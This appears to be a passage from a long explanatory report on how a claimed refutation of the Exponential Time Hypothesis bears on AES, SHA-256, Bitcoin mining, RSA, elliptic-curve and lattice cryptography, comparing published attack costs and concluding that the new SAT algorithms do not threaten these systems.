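In a paper dated 30 October and written with Anthropic's Claude models, Majdoddin has already lowered the 3-SAT thresholds of Anthropic's algorithm without changing its basic structure. The table gives the number of clauses above which the algorithm beats the best known methods for counting solutions.

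| Clauses per variable | Anthropic's version | Majdoddin's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^33,858 | 2^417 |
| 2 | 2^68,364 | 2^1,551 |
| 3 | 2^275,616 | 2^5,227 |
| 4.26 | 2^552,042 | 2^10,766 |

These are lower bounds on the true thresholds, because Majdoddin counted only the main term of the running time. The smallest, 2^417, is about 10^45 times the number of atoms in the observable universe. It applies to formulas with one clause per variable, but the standard way of turning a circuit into a formula produces three or four clauses for most gates, so the last two rows are the relevant ones for a cipher. For formulas with any number of clauses, Majdoddin estimates that the threshold falls from 2^(2.2 × 10^12) to 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables.

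Majdoddin also proved that, within the same simplified cost model, no algorithm built on the same grid pattern as Anthropic's can beat exhaustive search on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, however good its constants are. The theorem doesn't cover OpenAI's algorithm. Majdoddin considered improvements to that algorithm that seemed justified but that the paper doesn't prove, and even with them the threshold stayed near 2^370,000. A different kind of algorithm could escape both limits, but nobody has published one. The shorter proofs by O'Donnell and Kintali don't lower the thresholds, because they sacrifice speed for simplicity. All the thresholds researchers have stated are far beyond the size of any formula a computer could store.

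Even a very low threshold might not help against a cipher, because the formula has far more variables than the key has bits. If the constant C were only 1, with base-2 logarithms, OpenAI's algorithm would still need about 2^8,500 steps on the formula for AES, compared with 2^128 for guessing the key.

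## Ciphers, hash functions and Bitcoin mining

The refutation looks most dangerous for ciphers and hash functions, because the problem of breaking one can be written directly as a SAT formula. AES-128 and SHA-256 are the most widely used examples.

AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, is a symmetric cipher, in which sender and receiver share one secret key. AES-128 encrypts a message in 128-bit blocks with a 128-bit key. Each block goes through ten rounds of the same few operations, which substitute bytes, move them around, mix them and add in material from the key.

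SHA-256 is a hash function and has no key. It turns a message of any length into a 256-bit hash, with 64 steps for each 512 bits of the message. Anyone can compute a hash, but nobody should be able to find a message with a given hash, which takes about 2^256 tries by guessing, or a collision (two messages with the same hash), which takes about 2^128.

### Searching for a key with a SAT formula

An attacker who has one block of a message both before and after encryption can write the search for the key as a formula. *Modeling Techniques for Logic Locking* (2020) describes the standard conversion from circuit to formula, which works for AES as for any other circuit. The attacker fills in the two known blocks, and any solution contains a key that encrypts the first to the second. With a hash function, the attacker fills in the hash, and any solution contains a message with that hash.

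Cryptographers have known this for decades. *CDCL(Crypto) SAT Solvers for Cryptanalysis* (2020) cites a 1999 paper by Fabio Massacci on key search with SAT programs.

Most of the variables represent intermediate values, not the key or the message. *Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions via Cube-and-Conquer* (2022) reports that the formula for MD4, a 48-step hash function from 1990, has 8,513 variables and 89,601 clauses. The message accounts for 512 variables and the 128-bit hash for 128, which leaves 7,873 for intermediate values. According to *CryptoMiniSat Switches-Optimization for Solving Cryptographic Instances* (2021), each additional pair of known texts enlarges the AES formula by another set of equations but adds no key bits.

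An attacker can reduce the number of variables by accepting more clauses. *Recovering AES Keys with a Deep Cold Boot Attack* (2021) uses a formula that covers the AES key material but not the encryption. The formula has 1,920 variables and 217,984 clauses, more than 110 per variable.

### Why a faster 3-SAT algorithm is not an attack

Guessing an AES-128 key takes at most 2^128 tries, however large the circuit is, but the running times of the October algorithms depend on the total number of variables.

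The table shows how much difference this makes. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, described the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as roughly exp(n/√log(n)). The last column uses this formula exactly, with natural logarithms and no hidden constant, which heavily favors the algorithm. The column before it is for the imaginary algorithm that runs in time 2^(√n). The AES and SHA-256 rows assume one variable per gate.

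| Problem | Variables (n) | Guessing | 2^(√n) | exp(n/√log n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a message with a given MD4 hash | 8,513 | 2^128 | 2^92 | about 2^4,100 |
| Find an AES-128 key | about 20,000 | 2^128 | 2^141 | about 2^9,200 |
| Find a message with a given SHA-256 hash | about 100,000 | 2^256 | 2^316 | about 2^42,500 |

Even on this generous reading, OpenAI's algorithm is far slower than guessing in every row. It would need fewer than 2^128 steps only on formulas with at most about 200 variables. A formula for AES has more than that, because the key takes up 128 variables and each of the ten rounds produces another 128 bits.

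An algorithm that took 2^(√n) steps would be a greater threat. It would beat guessing on MD4, and it would lose to guessing on AES only because the formula has a variable for every gate. With a compact formula of 5,000 variables, it would take about 2^71 steps. The size of the formula is therefore ample protection against the October algorithms, but it would not protect a cipher from every possible subexponential algorithm.

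Compact formulas don't make the October algorithms practical, because extra clauses raise thresholds that are already too high to reach, and the MD4 formula has more than ten clauses per variable.

An attacker would want an algorithm that finds a suitable input to any circuit in far fewer than 2^k steps, where k is the number of unknown input bits. The October results provide this only for circuits whose number of gates stays roughly proportional to k, and only for enormous k. AES-128 has more than 150 gates per key bit, and its k can't become enormous either, because AES keys have at most 256 bits.

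### How SAT solvers have fared

SAT solvers, the programs engineers use to solve SAT formulas, are a more realistic threat than the October algorithms. They have no useful guarantee on running time, but they are often very fast. *Towards non-independence of modular additions in searching differential trails of ARX ciphers* (2022) notes that modern solvers can handle formulas with millions of variables. Size alone therefore doesn't make a formula with 20,000 variables safe, and researchers have to test experimentally whether solvers can break a cipher.

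Researchers usually start with a version of the cipher or hash function that has fewer rounds or steps. The difficulty tends to rise very suddenly as steps are added. For SHA-1, the predecessor of SHA-256, *Adaptive Restart and CEGAR-based Solver for Inverting Cryptographic Hash Functions* (2016) reports that solvers found a message for a given hash in under a second with 20 steps, but needed two to three days with 23, at least 170,000 times as long. Nobody could go further in a reasonable time, and the full function has 80 steps. The 2022 study of MD4 got to 43 of its 48 steps by adding constraints that simplify the search. The method could not handle the last five steps, even though MD4 is an old and weak design for which other researchers found collisions in the 1990s.

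Solvers have made less progress with AES. The 2021 CryptoMiniSat study recovered keys from a small version with three rounds and a 64-bit key, mostly within hours. *On Cryptographic Attacks Using Backdoors for SAT* (2018) considers attacks that guess some unknown bits and leave the rest to a solver. It estimates that attacking a weakened AES-128 this way would take 1.45 × 10^15 seconds, or 46 million years, on one processor core, and compares the result with an earlier attack on two and a half rounds. *QGCL* (2026), which combines solvers with quantum search, used simplified 100-bit stand-ins for AES to keep the formulas manageable.

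Solvers are more useful when the attacker has extra information. The 2021 cold boot study, for instance, is about reconstructing an AES key from a damaged copy left in a computer's memory. Solvers also help cryptanalysts with parts of a larger attack. *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (2024) combined a solver with a computer algebra system and found a collision for 38 of the 64 steps of SHA-256, but only by changing the starting values that the standard prescribes.

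None of these results depends on ETH. Solvers were just as fast on 25 October as on 27 October.

### What confidence in AES and SHA-256 rests on

Nobody has proved that AES or SHA-256 is hard to break, even assuming ETH or any other standard hypothesis about SAT. In *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, Bernstein and Lange (2013) describe the 128-bit security of AES as a conjecture and say they think extensive cryptanalysis supports it.

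Bernstein and Lange also found a flaw in the usual definition of 128-bit security. In the literature on provable security, it means that no attack algorithm exists that takes fewer than about 2^128 steps. They gave overwhelming evidence that such algorithms do exist for AES-128. An algorithm could, for example, contain a huge table of precomputed results, but computing the table would take at least as long as trying every key. The security of AES depends on nobody being able to find and run a fast attack, and complexity theory has no good way to express that.

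In differential cryptanalysis, an attacker encrypts many pairs of messages with a chosen difference and looks for output differences that occur more often than they would by chance. AES's designers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, proved that no single pattern of differences holds through four rounds of AES with a probability above 2^-150. There are only 2^128 possible blocks, so an attacker could not collect enough pairs to notice such a pattern. The proof rules out only the simplest differential attacks, and it makes no assumption about SAT.

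The rest of the evidence comes from attempts to break the cipher. NIST, the US standards agency, selected AES in 2000 after a public competition. Its report noted attacks on six or seven of the ten rounds, although the seven-round attack needed almost every possible message block. NIST considered the margin adequate. In 2013 Patrick Derbez, Pierre-Alain Fouque and Jérémy Jean reduced the time, data and memory needed to attack seven rounds to a little under 2^100 each. In July 2026 an Anthropic model made a seven-round attack 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack still needs an impractical amount of data, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). The best published attack on all ten rounds, from 2011, refines exhaustive search and takes about 2^126 steps instead of 2^128.

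The National Security Agency designed SHA-256 and never published its reasoning, and NIST's standard simply states that finding a collision or a message that matches a given hash is computationally infeasible. All the public evidence has therefore had to come from outsiders. They published collisions for up to 24 steps in 2008, and for 31 steps with the standard starting values in 2024. The record for finding a message with a given hash dates from 2011 and covers 45 steps, but that attack is less than twice as fast as guessing.

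Like the case for ETH, this evidence comes from failed attempts, and AI could produce a surprise here too. It is more informative, though, because researchers can measure how far each attempt gets. Researchers also had plenty of warning before earlier hash functions were broken. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published a theoretical collision attack on SHA-1 in 2005, twelve years before anyone produced an actual collision.

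In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Jean-Philippe Aumasson (2026), who helped design the hash function BLAKE3, gives another reason to expect the record to hold. He argues that designers of ciphers and hash functions deliberately remove any mathematical structure that would let an attacker describe the computation more simply. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom he quotes, calls such designs "very messy and hard to untangle". There are exceptions, such as Poseidon, a hash function with a cleaner algebraic form that some blockchain projects use in their proof systems. Aumasson was writing in July about AI models, not ETH, and as a designer he has a stake in the question, but his argument applies equally to a new theorem about SAT.

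No cryptographer seems to have published an analysis of what the refutation means for AES or SHA-256. The closest is *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026), a post of 28 November by the consultant John D. Cook, though Cook does not discuss ETH in it. He writes that AES and SHA-256 have "a high ratio of muddle to mathematics", so few people expect a mathematical breakthrough to threaten them. He is more worried about public-key encryption, which has more structure to exploit.

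### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin uses SHA-256 for mining and a signature scheme called ECDSA for proving ownership of coins, as *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (Stone, 2026) explains. Mining is how the network adds a new block of transactions about every ten minutes. A miner assembles a block and applies SHA-256 twice to its header, an 80-byte summary. If the result, read as a number, is below a certain target, the miner wins new coins and fees. Otherwise the miner changes a counter in the header and tries again.

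According to an Ars Technica report reposted by Whatschat, the whole Bitcoin network would need roughly 9 billion years to try every AES-128 key. That is about 1.2 × 10^21 tries a second, or 2^79 in ten minutes.

Mining can also be written as a SAT formula, with the changeable parts of the header as the unknowns. With one variable per gate, the formula would have at least 200,000 variables, because the header goes through the SHA-256 circuit more than once. Aaronson's version of the running time gives about 2^82,600 steps for a formula of that size, compared with 2^79 for ordinary mining. A faster algorithm would have less room to improve on guessing here than in a key search, because many headers win and the miner needs only one.

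Miners have a strong incentive to look for shortcuts. Jonathan Heusser tried mining with a SAT solver in 2013, but miners kept using brute force. Timo Hanke described the best-known improvement, AsicBoost, in 2016. It reuses part of the calculation from one try to the next, which saves about 20% of the work.

If somebody found a much faster mining method, the network would make the target harder to hit. It adjusts the target every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, to keep blocks about ten minutes apart. In the meantime, the discoverer could earn most of the new coins. A discoverer with more than half of the network's mining power could also reverse their own recent payments and spend the same coins twice. Ethereum would be unaffected because it stopped using mining in 2022. Faster mining would not let anyone spend other people's bitcoins, because that requires the owner's signature.

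## RSA, elliptic curves and blockchain signatures

Signatures use public-key cryptography. A user's private and public keys must be mathematically related so that others can check a signature, but the private key must be hard to compute from the public key. This requires more mathematical structure than AES or SHA-256 has. Most public-key cryptography in use relies on the difficulty of factoring or of computing discrete logarithms, usually on elliptic curves.

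### Factoring and the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm

RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) describes it as the first practical public-key encryption algorithm available to the public, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced in 1977. A user picks two large random primes, p and q, and publishes their product N. Anyone who can factor N into p and q can compute the private key. Factoring 143 into 11 × 13 is easy, but in RSA-2048, N has 2,048 bits, or 617 decimal digits. Factoring N is the best published general method of breaking RSA, though nobody has proved that it is necessary.

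The elliptic-curve problem is about points on a curve. Bitcoin's curve is y² = x³ + 7, where all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a certain 256-bit prime. With 13 in place of that prime, the curve has just six points, plus an extra one that acts as zero. The point (7, 5) is on it because 5² = 25 and 7³ + 7 = 350 both leave remainder 12. A geometric rule gives the sum of any two points as another point. Starting from G = (7, 5) and adding G again and again produces all six:

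| k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kG | (7, 5) | (8, 5) | (11, 8) | (11, 5) | (8, 8) | (7, 8) |

The private key is the number k, and the public key is the point kG. Computing kG is quick even when k has 256 bits, because repeated doubling gives 2G, 4G, 8G and so on, and combining these takes the total to only a few hundred additions. The discrete logarithm problem is to find k from kG. Here one can look up (8, 8) in the table and read off k = 5, but the table for Bitcoin's curve would have about 2^256 columns.

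### Accounts on Bitcoin and Ethereum

Bitcoin and Ethereum both protect accounts with ECDSA signatures on the same elliptic curve, secp256k1. Since 2021 Bitcoin has also accepted Schnorr signatures on that curve. Neither network uses RSA to protect accounts, although RSA helps secure many websites, including cryptocurrency exchanges.

Ethereum's validators sign with a scheme called BLS on another curve, BLS12-381. Despite the curve's name, its group order is a 255-bit number (Valsorda, 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). BLS signatures need a curve with special structure, which also lets attackers work on an easier kind of discrete logarithm. Cryptographers therefore estimate the curve's security at around 120 bits, somewhat below 128.

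An attacker may not have the public key. Many Bitcoin addresses and the addresses of ordinary Ethereum accounts contain only a hash of it. The key becomes visible when the owner first sends a transaction. People tend to keep using the same Ethereum account, so the keys of most active accounts are already visible. Bitcoin's newer Taproot addresses contain the key itself.

### Published attack costs

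The fastest published way to factor large RSA numbers on an ordinary computer is the number field sieve, which mathematicians developed from an idea of John Pollard's in 1988. Its running time is roughly

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

This is subexponential in the length of N, because the exponent grows only a little faster than the cube root of the number of bits. Leaving out lower-order terms, the formula gives about 2^87 steps for a 1,024-bit number and 2^117 for a 2,048-bit one, so doubling the length adds 30 to the exponent. NIST rates RSA-2048 slightly lower, at 112-bit security.

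For a well-chosen elliptic curve, the best published general method on an ordinary computer takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of points. A 256-bit curve therefore costs about 2^128 steps. NIST's guidelines on key management match the two systems as follows:

| Security level | RSA key length | Elliptic-curve key length |
|---|---|---|
| 112 bits | 2,048 | 224 |
| 128 bits | 3,072 | 256 |
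| 192 bits | 7,680 | 384 |
| 256 bits | 15,360 | 512 |

From the first row to the last, the elliptic-curve key slightly more than doubles in length, while the RSA key becomes seven and a half times as long. RSA needs the extra length because of the number field sieve.

Actual computations have stayed well below these sizes. In 2020 a team factored an 829-bit RSA number with the equivalent of about 2,700 years of work on a single processor core. By the formula above, RSA-2048 would take about 200 billion times as much work. In 2009 researchers solved a discrete logarithm on a 112-bit curve with more than 200 PlayStation 3 consoles. A 256-bit curve would take 2^72 (about 5 × 10^21) times as much work.

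No published result of 2026 has changed the figures for RSA-2048 or 256-bit curves. America 2.0's *Has RSA encryption been broken?* (2026), a draft tracker of such claims, had found neither a new factoring algorithm nor a demonstration on a full-size key by 28 November. But in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that the two companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Tangermann's *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (2026) cites a New York Times report that elliptic curves are affected. No method or estimate of the work required has been published, so 2^128 is still the best public figure for curves, but someone may already know an attack that takes less work.

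### Why ETH never supported either problem

To prove from ETH that factoring is hard, theorists would have needed a way to turn every 3-SAT formula into a factoring problem of similar size, so that a fast factoring algorithm would also solve 3-SAT quickly. Nobody has found a way to do this for factoring or discrete logarithms, and neither problem is known to be NP-hard.

3-SAT probably can't be efficiently reduced to factoring. Factoring can be posed as the question of whether N has a prime factor below some limit, and a list of N's prime factors lets anyone check the answer quickly, whether it is yes or no. With 3-SAT, a solution proves a yes, but nobody knows a kind of short proof of a no that works for every formula without solutions. If the factoring question were NP-complete, such proofs would always exist, which most theorists think unlikely. The same argument applies to discrete logarithms.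 ETH could therefore have been true even if RSA keys were easy to factor.

Factoring didn't have the kind of hardness that ETH describes. Mathematicians had subexponential factoring algorithms by the early 1980s, well before anyone proposed ETH, so a version of ETH for factoring would have been false from the start. RSA was widely used despite this.

Breaking an n-bit elliptic curve is believed to take about 2^(n/2) steps, which is fully exponential, like the running time ETH conjectured for SAT. The evidence for this figure does not depend on ETH. Victor Shoup proved in 1997 that any method that only adds and compares points, without using their coordinates, needs about as many steps as the square root of the number of points. His proof assumes nothing about SAT, but it leaves open whether a method that uses the coordinates could be faster. Such methods exist for a few special families of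 curves, which standards exclude. The security of the other curves depends on the conjecture that no faster method exists for them, which ETH would not have helped to prove.

### Factoring with a SAT solver

Translating in the opposite direction, from factoring to SAT, is easy because multiplication can be written as a circuit. Mosca and Verschoor (2019), in *Factoring semi-primes with (quantum) SAT-solvers*, tested how well SAT solvers factor numbers this way. They had planned to use the RSA challenge numbers, a public set of factoring targets. The smallest has 330 bits, and number-theoretic methods factored it within days in 1991. It was far too large for the SAT solvers, so Mosca and Verschoor generated much smaller numbers.

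Their formula describes a circuit that multiplies two unknown numbers by long multiplication, with the output fixed to N. They required the two factors to be about equally long, as in RSA, which leaves exactly two solutions, p × q and q × p. For an n-bit N, the formula has about 0.75n² variables and 4.25n² clauses. They ran MapleCOMSPS, the fastest solver in a 2016 competition, on a laptop, testing 100 numbers of each length five times each.

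The solver's running time doubled with roughly every two bits added to N. Mosca and Verschoor put the number of operations at no more than about 2^16.8 × 2^(0.495n) for an n-bit N. That is almost the same growth rate as trial division, which divides N by one candidate after another and takes about 2^(n/2) divisions. Trial division was also much faster at the sizes they tested. The mathematics program SageMath factored nearly all numbers of up to 100 bits in under 0.025 seconds.

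The solver seems to have done something close to guessing one factor and working out the other. Mosca and Verschoor tried a multiplication circuit that needs fewer gates for large numbers, then 100 solvers with different random choices, then 100 numbers in a single formula, but none of these made the approach efficient.

They also considered whether a quantum computer could make the solver practical. They assumed that it would need only the square root of the solver's steps and could perform 10^40 steps a second, which is fast enough for even an ordinary computer to break RSA-2048 in an instant. Factoring a 768-bit RSA number would still take about a hundred times the age of the universe, whereas the number field sieve had factored one in about 2,000 core-years. The estimate extrapolates a long way from very small numbers, but the gap is so wide that even a large error would not change the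 conclusion.

Some published quantum factoring experiments used similar translations, and Mosca and Verschoor were unimpressed by them. They called the quantum computation in one experiment "a complicated way of flipping a coin", because the simplifications made beforehand had already narrowed the unknown factor of 291,311 to 523 or 557, its two factors.

Later researchers have used solvers for smaller tasks. *On speeding up factoring with quantum SAT solvers* (2019) uses SAT for one step of the number field sieve, where even a small quantum speedup would make the whole method faster. In 2024 Yameen Ajani and Curtis Bright combined a solver with an algebraic method to factor numbers when some bits of the primes have leaked. Neither approach reduces the computation needed to factor an ordinary RSA key on an ordinary computer.

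The October algorithms are much worse at this than the solver. For RSA-2048, Mosca and Verschoor's formula has about 3.1 million variables and 17.8 million clauses. Using Aaronson's generous version of its running time, OpenAI's algorithm would need about 2^1,170,000 steps, compared with 2^1,024 for trial division and 2^117 for the number field sieve. Even the hypothetical algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time 2^(√n) would take about 2^1,774 steps.

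A smaller circuit would not change this. The smallest known circuits for multiplying very large n-bit numbers have on the order of n log n gates. The exponent in OpenAI's bound still grows faster than n on the resulting formulas, so the algorithm falls further behind trial division as N gets longer. The formula for elliptic curves would be far larger than for RSA, because the circuit has to perform hundreds of point additions, each requiring several multiplications of 256-bit numbers.

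### What would threaten these systems

The danger to RSA and elliptic curves comes from large quantum computers and from advances on factoring or discrete logarithms themselves, and the refutation of ETH is not such an advance.

RSA has been through such an advance before. In 1977 its inventors challenged readers of *Scientific American* to factor a 129-digit number, which Rivest estimated would take 40 quadrillion years. Carl Pomerance devised a faster method, the quadratic sieve, in 1981, and some 600 volunteers used it to factor the number in 1994. RSA survived because its users moved to longer keys. Moving to longer keys would be harder for Bitcoin, because the network's participants would have to agree on new rules and owners would then have to move their coins to new addresses.

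Careless key generation has also exposed real keys without any advance in mathematics. America 2.0 gives two examples. In 2012 researchers recovered the private keys of tens of thousands of network devices that had used too little randomness, and in 2017 a flaw in Infineon security chips made some 2,048-bit RSA keys practical to factor.

A quantum computer would threaten both systems because Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm solves the problems they rely on in polynomial time. Craig Gidney of Google estimated in 2025 that a machine with fewer than a million noisy qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, could factor an RSA-2048 number in under a week. Elliptic curves may be broken first. Martin Roetteler and colleagues estimated in 2017 that breaking a 256-bit curve would take 2,330 error-corrected qubits, compared with 6,146 for 3,072-bit RSA, although the two are equally strong against ordinary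 computers.

There may be little warning before a quantum computer can break RSA-2048. Mosca and Verschoor note that multiplying an ordinary computer's resources by a constant lets the number field sieve factor numbers only a few bits longer. With Shor's algorithm, a similar increase in a quantum computer's resources multiplies the length by a constant, so the first machine to factor small numbers reliably could need only a few enlargements to break RSA-2048.

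## Lattice-based cryptography and the lower bounds that assumed ETH

Shor's algorithm does not apply to lattice problems, which is the main reason NIST chose lattice schemes for two of its first three post-quantum standards. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. ML-KEM is already widely used. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) lists Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage among the products that use or support it.

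ETH was more closely connected to lattice-based schemes than to any other widely deployed cryptography. Starting in 2017, theorists proved that certain lattice problems would take exponential time if ETH or a stronger hypothesis held. Nobody had proved anything similar about AES, RSA or elliptic curves.

### Short vectors and close vectors

A lattice is a regular grid of points, formed by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of a few given vectors, called a basis. The number of vectors in the basis is the lattice's rank, n. For example, the basis b₁ = (4, 9) and b₂ = (5, 13) generates a lattice of rank 2, which contains b₂ − b₁ = (1, 4), b₁ + b₂ = (9, 22) and infinitely many other points.

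The shortest vector problem (SVP) is to find the nonzero lattice point nearest to the origin. Here the answer is 3b₁ − 2b₂ = (2, 1). Its length is about 2.2, whereas b₁ and b₂ have lengths of about 9.8 and 13.9.

The closest vector problem (CVP) is to find the lattice point nearest to a given target, which need not be in the lattice. Suppose the target is (5, 5). An obvious method is to write it in terms of the basis, as 5.71b₁ − 3.57b₂, and round the coefficients. That gives 6b₁ − 4b₂ = (4, 2), which is 3.2 away from the target. But the same lattice has a shorter basis, (2, 1) and (−1, 3), in which the target's coefficients are 2.86 and 0.71. Rounding them to 3 and 1 gives (5, 6), which is 1 away and is the nearest lattice point.

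Anyone who has a short basis for a lattice can solve problems that are difficult for someone with only a long one. Computing a short basis from a long one is easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient way to do it in several hundred.

Both problems also have approximate versions. Solving SVP within a factor of 1.5 means finding a nonzero vector at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, such as (−1, 3), which has a length of 3.2.

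Theorists also vary the definition of length. In the ℓ_p norm, one raises the size of each coordinate to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. The case p = 2 is ordinary Euclidean length, which matters most for attacks on cryptography.

### Lower bounds from 2017

In *On the Quantitative Hardness of CVP* (2017), Bennett, Golovnev and Stephens-Davidowitz found a very compact way to turn logical formulas into lattices. They started from Max-2-SAT, the problem of satisfying as many two-term clauses as possible, which is hard even though 2-SAT is easy.

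The lattice has a basis vector for each variable and a coordinate for each clause. For the clause "x or y", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the coordinate is 2x + 2y and the target's coordinate is 3. If both variables are false, the coordinate is 0, which misses the target by 3. The other three settings give 2 or 4, which miss by 1. Additional coordinates with very large entries ensure that any lattice point using a multiple of a basis vector other than 0 or 1 is far from the target. The closest lattice point therefore gives a setting that satisfies as many clauses as possible.

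A Max-2-SAT formula with n variables becomes an instance of the closest vector problem (CVP) on a lattice of rank n. Earlier translations from 3-SAT produced lattices of rank Cn, with C above 1,000. Theorists already knew that a 2^(o(n)) algorithm for Max-2-SAT would give one for 3-SAT, so if ETH had been true, no algorithm could have solved CVP in time 2^(o(n)). This holds for every ℓ_p norm with finite p, including the Euclidean norm (p = 2).

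SVP is harder to handle because it has no target, and the lattice may contain short vectors unrelated to the formula. Aggarwal and Stephens-Davidowitz (2017), in *(Gap/S)ETH Hardness of SVP*, solved this by attaching a second lattice, which multiplies the number of vectors that correspond to solutions. They then thinned out the combined lattice at random until only such vectors were likely to remain. For p > 2, the second lattice can be the grid of all integer points. That grid doesn't work for Euclidean length, so their proof needed lattices with exponentially many shortest vectors. Serge Vlăduţ proved in 2018 that such lattices exist.

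The table gives the main results of the two papers. The first three rows come from Bennett and colleagues and the rest from Aggarwal and Stephens-Davidowitz.

| Problem | Norm | Running time ruled out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact CVP | every finite p | 2^(o(n)) | ETH |
| Exact CVP | almost all p, but not p = 2 | 2^((1−ε)n) | SETH |
| CVP within some constant factor | every finite p | 2^(o(n)) | Gap-ETH |
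| Exact SVP | almost all p above 2.14 | 2^(n/C), where C depends on p | randomized SETH |
| SVP within some constant factor | p > 2 | 2^(o(n)) | randomized Gap-ETH |
| SVP within some constant factor | p from 1 to 2 | 2^(o(n)) | non-uniform Gap-ETH, plus lattices with exponentially many shortest vectors |

Only the SETH rows give an explicit exponent. For SVP with p = 3, C is about 3.02, so the bound is roughly 2^(0.33n). Neither SETH row covers Euclidean length (p = 2). The CVP bound holds for values of p arbitrarily close to 2, but Bennett and colleagues showed that their approach cannot work at p = 2. Researchers kept trying without success, as is clear from the title of *Why we couldn't prove SETH hardness of the Closest Vector Problem* (2022).

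### Which assumptions are now false

All the hypotheses about satisfiability in the table are false. The October result refutes ETH and SETH directly. Gap-ETH is the hypothesis that no 2^(o(n)) algorithm can distinguish satisfiable 3-SAT formulas from formulas in which at most some fixed fraction of the clauses, less than 1, can be true at once. An algorithm that decides satisfiability can also make this distinction, so Gap-ETH is false too.

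The randomized and non-uniform versions, which extend the hypotheses to algorithms that make random choices or use a different program for each input size, fail too. OpenAI's algorithm does neither, but it still refutes both versions because they also cover algorithms without these features.

Before the refutation, lattice researchers had treated Gap-ETH as a riskier assumption than ETH. In *Mind the Gap?*, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) called it "stronger" and tried to avoid relying on it. They proved from ETH alone that no 2^(o(n)) algorithm approximates CVP within a certain constant factor, and from randomized ETH the same for SVP in ℓ_p norms with p > 2. They also proved lower bounds for bounded distance decoding, a version of CVP in which the target is guaranteed to lie fairly near the lattice. They had no bound from ETH alone for Euclidean SVP. The refutation eighteen months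 later showed that ETH was false, and with it Gap-ETH and Gap-SETH, the assumptions named in the title of *Improved Hardness of BDD and SVP Under Gap-(S)ETH* (2021).

The translations are still correct. A 2^(cn)-time algorithm for CVP would still give an algorithm for Max-2-SAT with the same exponent, and the best Max-2-SAT algorithm that Bennett and colleagues knew of takes about 2^(0.79n) steps. Translating Max-2-SAT into 3-SAT adds variables for every clause, so the October algorithms speed up Max-2-SAT this way only if the number of clauses per variable stays limited. A fast algorithm for exact CVP would therefore still surprise people who study Max-2-SAT. Both 2017 papers also note that their SETH bounds need only a potentially weaker assumption about maximum satisfiability, so these bounds may partly survive for non-Euclidean norms.

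### What ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on

ML-KEM relies on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations whose right-hand sides have small random errors added. Without the errors, the equations are easy to solve. For example, 3s + 5t = 14 and 2s + 7t = 5, where only the remainder after division by 17 matters, have the solution s = 2, t = 5. In LWE, the secret consists of hundreds of such unknowns. The possible error-free right-hand sides form a lattice, and the published ones lie close to one of its points, so recovering the secret is a kind of bounded distance decoding.

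The standards use Module-LWE, in which the unknowns come in blocks of 256 whose algebraic structure makes keys smaller. ML-KEM has two, three or four blocks, depending on the security level. ML-DSA relies on Module-LWE and a related problem about finding short vectors.

Oded Regev, who introduced LWE in 2005, proved that solving it on random inputs would give a quantum algorithm for approximating the length of a lattice's shortest vector, even in the worst case. *On Lattices, Learning with Errors* relies on the conjecture that no efficient algorithm can approximate this length to within any polynomial factor. Such an approximation can be loose. If the factor were n^1.5 and n were 512, an estimate more than 11,000 times too long would be acceptable. *Beyond LWE* (2026) cites a similar theorem by Adeline Langlois and Damien Stehlé for Module-LWE.

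The ETH bounds showed that finding an exact answer, or one within a small constant factor, would take exponential time. They did not cover approximation within n^1.5, so a fast algorithm for that could have broken ML-KEM without contradicting ETH. The bounds also concerned the worst case, whereas ML-KEM needs random lattices to be hard. They were asymptotic, so they gave no minimum running time for lattices of any particular size.

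### How designers chose the parameters

To attack a scheme like ML-KEM, cryptanalysts use lattice reduction, which gradually replaces a long basis with a shorter one. The method solves SVP exactly or nearly exactly in one block of the lattice at a time. Larger blocks produce shorter vectors but take much more time. The block size depends on how short the vectors must be to reveal the secret.

The fastest methods for solving SVP inside a block are sieves, which start with a very large collection of lattice vectors and combine pairs of them to get shorter ones. Aggarwal and Stephens-Davidowitz give the running time of the fastest sieve as (3/2)^(n/2), or about 2^(0.292n). This figure is heuristic because the analysis assumes that the vectors behave as if they were random. The best algorithm with a full proof takes about 2^n time.

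Aggarwal and colleagues estimate that breaking the weakest of the new standards requires solving SVP in roughly 400 dimensions. A sieve would take about 2^117 steps to do this, since 0.292 × 400 ≈ 117. Designers call this kind of estimate Core-SVP. It is deliberately low, because it counts only one call to the sieve and leaves out the work of storing and searching a huge list of vectors.

ML-DSA's designers took the same approach. In their original paper, they wrote that they analyzed attacks "from a very favorable, to the attacker, viewpoint" (quoted in Bernstein, 2024, *Algorithms for attacking lattices*). A review of ML-KEM sponsored by the Japanese government and published by PQShield (2026) used both Core-SVP and a more detailed cost model. It concluded that all three versions meet or exceed their security targets, the lowest of which is to be as hard to break as AES-128.

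These estimates don't depend on ETH or any other hypothesis about 3-SAT, so the refutation doesn't change them, though better attacks do. In February 2026 Bernstein pointed to a new paper that claimed to take "another few bits" off ML-KEM's security level, and he thought this improvement would combine with a larger one from October 2025. He has also criticized people who defend ML-KEM by citing theorems like Langlois and Stehlé's. *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog, is his reply to one of these people.

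### Lattice attacks that use the refutation

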